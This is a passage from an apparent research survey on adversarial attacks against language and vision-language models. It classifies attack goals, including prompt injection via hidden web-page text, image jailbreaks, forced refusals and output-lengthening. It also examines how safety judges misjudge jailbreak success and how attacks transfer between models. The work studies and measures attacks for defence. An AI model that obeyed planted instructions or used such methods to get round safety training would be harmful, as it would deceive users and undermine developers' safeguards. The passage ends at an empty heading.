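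*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) classes an attack as a safety bypass if it succeeds as soon as the model writes harmful text, such as the source code of a virus, and as hijacking if it succeeds only when the model acts, for example by running that code. The distinction is useful because a content filter can stop the text, but stopping the action requires limits on what the model may access.

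An attacker can also force a chosen output as a step toward a later goal. Ye and colleagues describe an attack in which an image makes the model begin its first reply with an instruction chosen by the attacker. That reply becomes part of the conversation, and the model follows the instruction in later turns. The success set for the first turn is a single string, but the attacker's real aim is to influence the later replies, without specifying their exact wording. Ye and colleagues mark the method as targeted and untargeted but not as a jailbreak, although they write that the model loses its safety mechanisms in later turns.

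### Needless refusals

An attacker may want the model to refuse. Suppose a shop doesn't want shopping assistants to compare its prices with its rivals' prices, so it hides text on its web page that makes an assistant decline. The user's request is harmless, and the assistant should make the comparison. Each input in A combines the user's request with a page the shop can publish, and S contains every refusal.

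An attack that a shop uses to make an assistant refuse a price comparison is a jailbreak in reverse, because it turns an answer into a refusal. Many wordings of the refusal will do, so the shop doesn't need the assistant to produce a fixed string. An untargeted attack on the comparison would also succeed if the assistant got the prices wrong, but an error that made the shop look more expensive than it is would be a failure for the shop. The outputs that meet the shop's goal are therefore a much smaller subset of those that would count as success for an untargeted attack.

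If the service has a two-label filter, the attacker can instead try to make the filter label a harmless input "unsafe". The targeted and untargeted goals are again the same, with S = {unsafe}.

Vassilev and colleagues describe related attacks with planted text. In one, the attacker tells the model that it may not use a tool such as web search, which disables part of the service without causing a complete refusal. In another, the attacker makes the model produce the marker that ends a response, so the user gets an empty reply. An empty reply would belong in S for the shop, but not for an attacker who wants to embarrass the developer by making the model look overcautious. Models also refuse harmless requests when there is no attacker, as when Claude 4.6 Opus declined many rearranged maths problems. An evaluator therefore has to compare the refusal rate with and without the planted text.

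### Very long outputs

Some attackers want the model to keep writing. Generating text costs money and occupies hardware, so a provider pays for every unnecessary token, and other users may have to wait. The success set depends only on length:

S = {y : y has more than L tokens}

The attacker can also treat response length as the reward and maximise its average. An obvious surrogate loss is the probability of the marker that ends the response. If that probability is 1 in 200 at every step, the average response is 200 tokens long, and lowering it to 1 in 2,000 raises the average to 2,000. Ye and colleagues describe similar image attacks, which delay the end marker and also encourage variety in the tokens. The resulting responses are long and often irrelevant.

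They understandably mark this method as untargeted, since irrelevant text is usually a wrong answer, but the error is a side effect. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack on reasoning models that made nine leading models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. Those answers belong to C(x), so an untargeted attack that produced them would have failed. They also aren't forbidden, and the attacker didn't choose them in advance, so the attack has none of the three goals.

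In another cited study, five requests a minute were enough to cut a service to 1% of its capacity. The inputs an attacker can use depend on the victim. Someone attacking the provider can submit any prompt, while someone who wants to run up another customer's bill has to plant an image or document for that customer's model to read.

One method can cause both errors and long outputs, as Rajeev and colleagues' irrelevant sentences did. Either effect can occur without the other, so each needs its own success rate.

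### Sixteen methods with two labels

In their survey, Ye and colleagues mark 17 methods as jailbreaks and mark all of these except the attack by Qi and colleagues as untargeted too. They don't explain why they gave 16 methods both marks.

If the second mark means that a forbidden answer also counts as an incorrect one, then every jailbreak is an untargeted success and should have the mark. Qi and colleagues' attack lacks it, and a mark that every jailbreak had would be uninformative.

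Ye and colleagues probably use the mark to mean that the attacker accepts any harmful answer, whatever its wording. That describes most jailbreaks well, but it fits Qi and colleagues' attack equally well. Qi and colleagues counted any response that carried out the instruction, and the 66 sentences only guided the search. If Ye and colleagues left out the mark because the loss contains fixed sentences, they classified the attack by its surrogate loss and would have to treat other attacks the same way, including two that they describe as optimising images to elicit affirmative responses.

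Ye and colleagues mark the method of turning an instruction into a picture of text as untargeted, but not Qi and colleagues' image. These labels don't fit a third possible meaning of "untargeted", that an attack works for any request without the attacker adapting it. Qi and colleagues designed their image to do this, whereas a picture of text has to be made from a particular instruction.

For some papers, the two marks may refer to different experiments. Ye and colleagues mark an attack on Google's chatbot Bard as both untargeted and jailbreak, and say it makes Bard describe images incorrectly in 22% of cases. A wrong description counts as an untargeted success but isn't forbidden content, so the jailbreak mark must refer to something else in the Bard paper. *Image Hijacks* has all three marks, which makes sense because it has four sets of outputs that count as success.

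No single interpretation of the marks fits every row. The marks also distort any count based on them. Of the 28 methods, 24 are marked untargeted, but 16 of those are also marked as jailbreaks. A reader who uses the untargeted marks to estimate how much research aims at plain errors could count 24 methods instead of eight.

The practical remedy is to classify experiments instead of papers and to record the success set separately from the loss. The entry for Qi and colleagues would then list a loss based on fixed sentences, a success set containing any answer to the harmful instruction, and an admissible set with either a pixel budget or no limit.

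### Other ways to sort attacks

Three other classifications include attacks that the division into targeted, untargeted and jailbreak leaves out. One, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the property the attacker wants to violate. An availability attack stops people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it perform its task wrongly, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information. For generative models, the classification adds a misuse category, which includes jailbreaks.

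*When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on vision-language models into three categories. Jailbreaks aim to make the model produce harmful content, camouflage attacks to make it produce false information, and exploitation attacks to raise its running costs. According to the paper, jailbreaks are common against models built around a large language model but not against other vision-language models, such as CLIP. This follows from the definition of a jailbreak, which requires a model trained to refuse.

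Iyer and colleagues audited a much larger literature in May 2026. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, merged duplicates into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted these into 507 types. They placed each type in a grid of four targets and six techniques, defining each technique by the defence it gets around. They list search methods separately. For example, they treat the suffix search of Zou and colleagues as a way to generate attacks, and classify the suffixes it finds as safety bypasses that work by obscuring the request.

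Applying the definitions in each scheme to the hard cases gives roughly these results:

| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered photograph gets a wrong caption | Integrity | Camouflage | No row of its own |
| A user gets a forbidden answer | Misuse | Jailbreak | Safety bypass |
| An image leaks the user's message | Privacy | No obvious place | Information exfiltration |
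| A planted text makes an agent do another task | Integrity | No obvious place | System hijacking |
| A planted text causes a needless refusal | Availability | No obvious place | Service disruption |
| An input causes a very long output | Availability | Exploitation | Service disruption |

All three schemes distinguish attacks that lengthen outputs from attacks that make them wrong. Vassilev and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues also classify attacks that leak information separately, while the three-way division would have to treat them as an odd kind of targeted attack. The scheme of Dai and colleagues is the closest to the three-way division, but it groups targeted and untargeted errors together as "camouflage" and adds a category for attacks that increase resource use.

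Because of that merger, the labels "integrity" and "camouflage" don't show whether an attacker forced one particular caption, which is much harder, or caused any wrong one. Dai and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining targeted and untargeted attacks separately, with a loss and a budget for each, before they introduce their categories. The categories can be used alongside the targeted/untargeted division, since an attacker who wants to spread false information may or may not care which falsehood the model repeats.

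The grid of Iyer and colleagues has a larger gap, because none of its four targets is an ordinary wrong answer. They place 126 attacks that alter images in a single type under safety bypass, and propose dividing it by method, for example into gradient-based changes, patches and written words. Dividing this type by goal would show how many of the attacks get around safety training. They also classify Rajeev and colleagues' irrelevant sentences as service disruption, although these cause wrong answers to maths problems.

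The grid does show which goals are neglected. Safety bypasses account for 377 of the 507 types, and service disruption for only 27. None of the six public benchmarks in the audit tests service disruption, so a model could do well on all six and still be easy to manipulate into generating an endless response.

Separating targets from techniques also makes classification more consistent. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it agreed with the first about the target in 94.5% of cases, but about both the target and the technique in only 80.5%. The models apparently agree more easily on what an attacker wants than on how the attack works, although they can also agree on the wrong target when the right one is missing from the list.

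## How success is measured and why the rates are hard to compare

An attack's success rate depends on how success is tested as well as on the attack itself. Three papers may each report an 80% success rate but use different tests, so their rates may not be comparable.

The first attack, which is untargeted, cut the model's accuracy from 75% to 15%, so it spoiled 80% of the correct answers. Another researcher could report the same result as a 60-point drop or an 85% error rate, although the model already got 25% of the questions wrong without an attack. A fall in CIDEr from 100 to 20 is also an 80% drop, but it doesn't mean that 80% of the captions are wrong, because the score also falls if every caption gets somewhat worse.

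The second attack is targeted, and 80 of 100 outputs contain the sentence the attacker chose. The model would almost never have produced that sentence on its own, so the attack caused nearly all of the 80. If the test accepts approximate matches, the rate also depends on how close a match has to be, as it did in Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o.

For the third attack, a jailbreak, a judge classified 80 of 100 responses as harmful. The judge may have misclassified some of them, and the model might have answered some of the requests without the attack.

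| | Untargeted | Targeted | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test compares the output with | The right answer | The chosen answer | The request and a policy |
| Rate without an attack | The model's usual error rate | Almost zero | The share of plain requests it answers |
| Main source of measurement error | Right answers missing from the reference list | The threshold for a near match | The judge |

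Even two jailbreak studies may not measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing unlike quantities or on low-validity measurements. When Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the industry consortium MLCommons, they could not always reproduce published success rates (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). One reason they give is that studies count different things as success: a response that does not explicitly refuse, a substantive attempt to answer, or a response that achieves the harmful aim.

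### Checking judges against people

The loosest of these definitions is the easiest to automate. A program searches each response for typical refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method and several others with human ratings of 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak. Each rating was the median of five people's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

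| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the response is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a model trained as a judge | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with a scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The rank correlation compares the judge's ordering of the 17 jailbreaks with the human ordering. It is 1 if the two agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The search for refusal phrases had a negative correlation, meaning it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. For example, an earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

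Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. A response with a specificity of 0.75 and a convincingness of 0.25 scores 0.5. An average score of 0.8 is therefore not the same as an 80% success rate.

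Newer models have made judging harder. Zhu and colleagues used their 800 hand-labelled responses to check three judges: HarmBench's, JailbreakBench's and a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT. On Gemma 2, the true success rate was about 10%, but the judges' highest estimate was nearly 40%. None of the judges counted a direct refusal as a success, but they often counted incomplete or unfaithful answers. In one case, the model answered a request about planting a bomb on a plane with a joke about sowing and watering explosive seeds. All three judges classified the joke as harmful, and StrongREJECT scored it 0.93 out of 1.

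Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges using responses from older models, which mostly refused outright or gave harmful answers. HarmBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of Llama 2's responses but only 76.0% of Gemma 2's. StrongREJECT had the highest agreement of the three on Gemma 2, at 82.5%, although it had a small advantage because Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off score using the same 800 responses.

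Agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a judge when successful attacks are rare. A judge that called every response harmless would never detect a successful attack, yet it would have agreed with the human labels on about 90% of Gemma 2's responses. That is higher agreement than any of the three judges reached, and higher than the 86.0% of the improved judge that Zhu and colleagues built.

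### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, studied harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define two quantities:

success rate = P(the model gives an answer instead of refusing)

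jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The accuracy of jailbroken answers covers only the questions that the model answered, so a weak attack can still have a low tax.

Before it was trained to refuse them, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request for another, had a tax of 91% on these problems, which means that only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, largely preserved accuracy, as did fine-tuning the model to answer again. The model could therefore still solve the problems, and the loss under PAIR came from the attack rather than from the training to refuse.

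Part of PAIR's jailbreak tax may arise because it rewrites the question, which can change the answer. But TAP, a related attack, also had one of the highest taxes on these problems, even though Nikolić and colleagues had told its rewriting model to keep the core information unchanged.

The researchers found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, the proportion of the model's accuracy that is lost under the attack, so ranking attacks by success rate can be misleading. Suppose one attack gets an answer to 90% of a set of maths problems with a tax of 91%, while another gets an answer to only 20% but has no tax. The first produces a correct answer about 8% of the time and the second about 19%.

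The tax also appeared when a model's own safety training caused the refusals. Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and TAP both got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbroken answers were up to 26% less accurate than answers to similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

Jailbreak wording can make a model's answers worse even on questions it would not refuse. The workshop version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that several jailbreak techniques substantially lowered GPT-4's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with harmless multiple-choice questions.

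These experiments measure how an attack affects answers that are easy to grade. They don't show how dangerous a jailbroken model's advice about weapons would be, which also depends on the model's existing knowledge of the subject.

### Why studies of judges disagree

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

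By contrast, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, one of the same four judges, agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. In all five of its errors, it classified a harmless response as a successful attack.

The choice of responses probably explains much of this difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included only responses that StrongREJECT had already classified as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. This removed the easy cases. The low accuracy therefore applies to responses that one judge had already labelled harmful, correctly or not, and a judge that does badly on these can still do well on an ordinary mixture.

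However, the success rate depends on the responses that a judge flags, so errors among them matter. The paper counts 1,437 of the labelled responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but swaps their percentages. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings. If so, nearly four-fifths of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless, even though the human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the information to be correct.

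Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. Judges can also differ widely on the same model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama Guard's agreement with human labels ranged from 77% to 93% across the five models tested, so even a comparison that uses a single judge may favour some models over others.

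### Repeated tries

An attack that works on 2% of responses looks weak, but an attacker can often try again. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The same attack could therefore appear in one paper with a 2% success rate and in another with 87%.

The effect of repeated tries depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over many requests, and the attack always works on 2% of them and never on the rest. A hundred tries per request would then still succeed on only 2% of the requests. Real attacks usually fall between this case and full independence, as Xu and colleagues' repeated trials on MiniGPT-4 did. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the rate for each request before working out the effect of repeated tries.

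Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time. In those cases, an evaluation that stops at the first flagged response would record a successful jailbreak even though the model never produced anything harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 responses. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

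Multiplying by the precision makes sense if each request has one flagged response. If the precision is 30%, one flagged response has a 30% chance of being a real success, but five independent ones have an 83% chance of including at least one. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request.

The relevant rate depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry in private and recognise a good answer needs only one success. A third party who plants an altered photograph may get only one response from each user's model, so the rate per response is a better guide.

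### A baseline for jailbreaks

Untargeted attacks have an obvious baseline, the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. The MLCommons benchmark provides something similar for jailbreaks by giving each model the same hazardous request twice, once unmodified and once transformed by a jailbreak. The result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to transformed requests

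Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests and reported results for eleven attacks. The rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% without the attacks and 18.65% with them, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. Readers who saw only the second figure might overestimate the attacks' effect.

The baseline also changes which hazards look most affected:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, transformed request | Resilience gap (points) |
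|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Of the eleven hazards, intellectual property had the highest unsafe rate under attack, but the attacks raised the rate most for violent crimes, which the models rarely helped with when asked plainly.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the transformed requests, or answered in a form the automated judge could not read. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

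An attack can overcome refusals and still leave a gap of zero. If a model complied with ten of 100 plain requests, and then with ten different ones after the transformation, the two rates would be equal even though the attack overcame ten refusals. Reporting how many refusals turned into unsafe answers would reveal this. Some untargeted evaluations do something similar by counting only the inputs that the model originally got right.

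The 11.08% is also not a typical rate for hazardous requests, because Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of twelve models, then favoured those that most models handled safely. Their definition of unsafe is also broader than a jailbreaker's definition of success. For most hazards, a response that endorses the harmful behaviour counts as a violation even if it contains no usable information.

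Judge errors also make success rates hard to compare. On 859 human-labelled responses to jailbreaks, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses. These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled set probably contained more responses that were hard to judge. Its error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's results, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

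### More reasoning under three kinds of test

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used all three kinds of test in one OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much computation the company's o1 models used to reason before answering, and measured how this affected attacks.

| Task | What counts as success for the attacker | Effect of more reasoning |
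|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | The answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7 | Success generally fell towards zero |
| Questions with a web page containing planted instructions | The word "COMPROMISED" | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Altered photographs | Any wrong label | Accuracy generally rose |
| Misuse requests with a fixed set of 35 jailbreaks | A high StrongREJECT score | Resistance rose |
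| Misuse requests that an attacking model kept rewording | A high StrongREJECT score | Little evidence of improvement |

The first two tasks are targeted. The attacker specifies either a fixed output or a rule that gives one wrong answer for each problem, so success is easy to check. When the target output was the word "COMPROMISED", the automated judge and human evaluators always agreed.

When the attacker tried to make the model output the correct answer times 7, the attack rarely worked at the lowest reasoning levels, probably because the model reasoned too little to do the extra multiplication. The success rate rose with a little more reasoning, then fell towards zero as reasoning increased further.

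The photographs came from an earlier attack on Google's chatbot Bard, so nobody had optimised them against the o1 model. More reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered versions, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may be a general gain in accuracy. Separating the two requires a comparison with accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

The misuse requests had no such clear test. The attacking model had up to 25 tries to find wording that obtained relevant information, and it usually needed only a few, however long the o1 model reasoned. It often removed any sign of bad intent early on. OpenAI's policy might then allow an answer to the reworded request, but the judge compared that answer with the original request and could count it as a success. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch rather than to a failure of robustness. From the attacker's point of view,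 though, the attempt may still have worked, since the response contained information relevant to the original request.

They conclude that reasoning helps when the task is unambiguous. A further test supports this explanation. It used a set of OpenAI's own rules that left little room for interpretation, and more reasoning also made attacks less successful there. Breaking these rules is closer to a jailbreak than to a targeted error, so the clarity of the test may matter more than the type of goal. However, attackers in the maths tasks could write only inside a marked passage that the model had instructions to ignore, whereas in the misuse tasks they could write the whole prompt, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of ambiguity.

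Human testers provide some evidence that reasoning helps with real content policies too. Forty people tried to make o1-preview violate policies on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

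## Whether resistance to one goal protects against the others

Malik and colleagues tested more directly than most whether making a model resist wrong captions also makes it resist jailbreaks. They attacked a set of closely related vision-language models with targeted, untargeted and jailbreak attacks.

### Three goals, one family of models

All the models are versions of LLaVA that differ mainly in their image encoder. Standard CLIP has had no adversarial training. FARE is Schlarmann and colleagues' hardened version of CLIP, and Sim-CLIP is similar. ViT-B/16 was trained adversarially on image classification only. AdvXL-G was trained adversarially on a very large collection of captioned images, then on classification. AdvXLCLIP-L had only the captioned-image stage.

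For the untargeted goal, Malik and colleagues used the multi-stage attack with several reference answers and a budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about images.

| Encoder | CIDEr, unaltered | CIDEr, attacked | Question accuracy, unaltered | Question accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
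| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 13.12% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60% | 10.12% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81% | 22.40% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |

AdvXLCLIP-L does best under attack and loses little performance on unaltered images. It has the same architecture as CLIP and FARE, so its size doesn't explain the difference. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weakness to the requirement that its features stay close to CLIP's. But AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

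The targeted test used 25 photographs and three target captions: a web link, a request to reset a password, and an insult followed by a refusal to answer. With standard CLIP, nearly every attack succeeded at both 4/255 and 8/255. FARE gave partial resistance at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, so stopping the search too early is unlikely to explain this resistance. But the sample is small, and even if none of 75 independent attacks had succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

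In one failed attack at 8/255, the model with FARE still described a picture of a person at sunset as a black cat sitting on a table, which was not one of the three targets. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the caption did not change.

For the jailbreak test, Malik and colleagues paired altered images with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, and any response above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table shows the number of toxic responses.

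| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of the model also adversarially trained | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L cut the number of toxic responses by about half or more at every attack budget, although it wasn't trained against jailbreaks. FARE did nearly as well at the two smaller budgets but was worse than standard CLIP at the largest. AdvXLCLIP-L also did best against untargeted and targeted attacks, but FARE's result shows that resistance to those attacks can fail to protect against jailbreaks when the attacker has a larger budget.

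The size of the benefit is uncertain for three reasons. Malik and colleagues give no counts for unaltered images, so a model that produces less toxic text anyway would look more robust. A perfect search would never do worse with a larger budget, but the count for standard CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the budget quadrupled, so differences of a few dozen responses may reflect luck in the search. The classifier also measures toxicity rather than whether the response carries out a forbidden request.

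### Why one encoder can help against all three goals

When an attack enters through the pixels, it can affect the response only through the features that the encoder passes on. Suppose that no allowed change to the image can shift the probability of any set of responses by more than η. Then for every success set S,

P(Y ∈ S | x̃) ≤ P(Y ∈ S | x) + η for all x̃ ∈ A(x)

The bound doesn't depend on what the attacker wants. If η is 0.10 and the model is wrong about the unaltered image 25% of the time, an untargeted attack can succeed at most 35% of the time. A target caption that the model would never otherwise produce can appear at most 10% of the time. If the model already complies with a forbidden request 5% of the time, an altered image can raise this to at most 15%.

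None of these encoders has a proven value of η, but a measurement by Malik and colleagues suggests that robust encoders make it smaller. They compared the features of attacked and original images at the point where they enter the language model. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with standard CLIP and about 0.95 with the adversarially trained version of AdvXLCLIP-L, so with the robust encoder the language model receives nearly the same features as before the attack.

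This argument can't explain the jailbreak results at 128/255. With that budget, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square, so no encoder can preserve what the original showed. AdvXLCLIP-L may still make it harder to find an image that pushes the language model towards toxic text, because its features depend more on visible shapes than on faint noise. The difference could also arise because the search for an attack image worked less well, or because the model produces less toxic text even without an attack.

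### Routes around the encoder

The protection applies only to attacks that have to pass through the robust encoder. Malik and colleagues also built a model that combines the robust encoder AdvXL-G with standard CLIP, a fragile encoder that let the attacker bypass AdvXL-G. Under an untargeted attack at 8/255, the combined model's CIDEr score on COCO was 10.9, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone and 8.4 for CLIP alone.

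An attacker can also change an image in ways the perturbation budget doesn't allow. Malik and colleagues reduced the contrast of photographs at five levels of severity. From the mildest level to the most severe, the caption score fell by 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L but only 31% with standard CLIP. Increasing fog lowered the score by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 14% with standard CLIP. An attacker who may make such visible changes could therefore cause errors more easily in AdvXLCLIP-L, even though it resists small pixel changes better.

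A plain-text jailbreak rewords a forbidden request and doesn't use the image encoder, so a better encoder doesn't change how the model responds. Training the rest of the model on altered images might change how the language model responds to text, but there is no reason to expect it to refuse reworded requests more often. Malik and colleagues' jailbreaks all use perturbed images, so their results can't show whether such training increases these refusals. Their statement that visual robustness "generalizes to jailbreak threats" holds only for attacks through the image.

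Writing a forbidden instruction in a picture is a less obvious case, because the attack does pass through the encoder. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such pictures led five models to give harmful answers to 67% of requests on average, compared with 41% for the plain requests. A robust encoder should preserve what a person can see in an image, including legible writing, so if it works as intended, it will pass the instruction on to the language model.

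### Refusal training and wrong captions

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent wrong captions. A request to caption a photograph of horses is harmless, and the model should answer it. The training examples don't teach the model to notice altered pixels.

Indirect evidence suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily protect it against targeted attacks. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used open models to create images that they then used to attack commercial models. In their examples, the commercial models described the attacker's target, although the images still looked like the originals. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but this training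 evidently did not stop the attacks.

These examples don't show that refusal training has no effect, because commercial models differ from open ones in many other ways. A direct test would attack the same model with the same images before and after refusal training. Refusal training might help when the target output breaks a rule, as a phishing message would. It might also worsen results under untargeted attacks if the model refused to describe harmless but odd-looking photographs.

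### Transfer between models

Attacks on commercial models are usually developed on an open model and rely on transferring to the commercial one. Early evidence suggested that image jailbreaks transferred poorly. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was built on but had little or no effect on the others. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

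Images built on one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of that model. When two models started from identical weights and one received extra training data, an image built on the first raised the second's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Images built on eight near-copies transferred strongly to most closely related models, but attackers rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial system.

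Targeted caption attacks have transferred much better. Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in 2025. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports lower rates for the same attack: 65% on GPT-4o, 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% on Gemini 3 Flash and 34% on GPT-5-mini. The gap between the two GPT-4o results is large, so the attack's settings or the test of success probably differed. The lower rates on some newer models may mean this attack is becoming less effective, but Jia and colleagues report that their newer attack consistently does better than earlier ones.

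In this setting too, it is easier to cause any wrong description than a chosen one. Wang and colleagues made Claude 3.5 describe 67% of images wrongly but give the target description for only 26%. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports untargeted success of 68% on Claude 3.5 and 67% on GPT-4o. Its attacks count as successful when the caption's similarity to the image falls far enough, a loose test because a caption can become less similar without being wrong.

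By February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues had an image jailbreak that also transferred. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL and used it with many harmful requests to other models. They also reworded the requests, so not every success is due to the image. The table separates the effect of the image from that of the rewording for AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

| Model | Plain request | Changed text, no image | Changed text and image |
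|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounted for almost all of the attack's effect. On the other three models, the image accounted for most of it, even on GLM-4.1V, which is from a different family than the model used to build the image. The older attack by Qi and colleagues didn't transfer in the same tests. Its average success rate on models other than Qwen2-VL was 5.6%, compared with 6.0% for plain requests. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings.

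The jailbreak was much less effective on commercial models. Across three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 20% to 32%. On Claude 3 Haiku it rose from 6% to 16%. The published percentages suggest that each model received about 50 requests, so this increase amounts to about five responses. Cui, Li and colleagues had also left out the most harmful requests. Targeted captions start from a baseline near zero, so even their 34% success rate on GPT-5-mini is a larger effect than the jailbreak's average rise of 12 points.

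### Why captions transfer more easily

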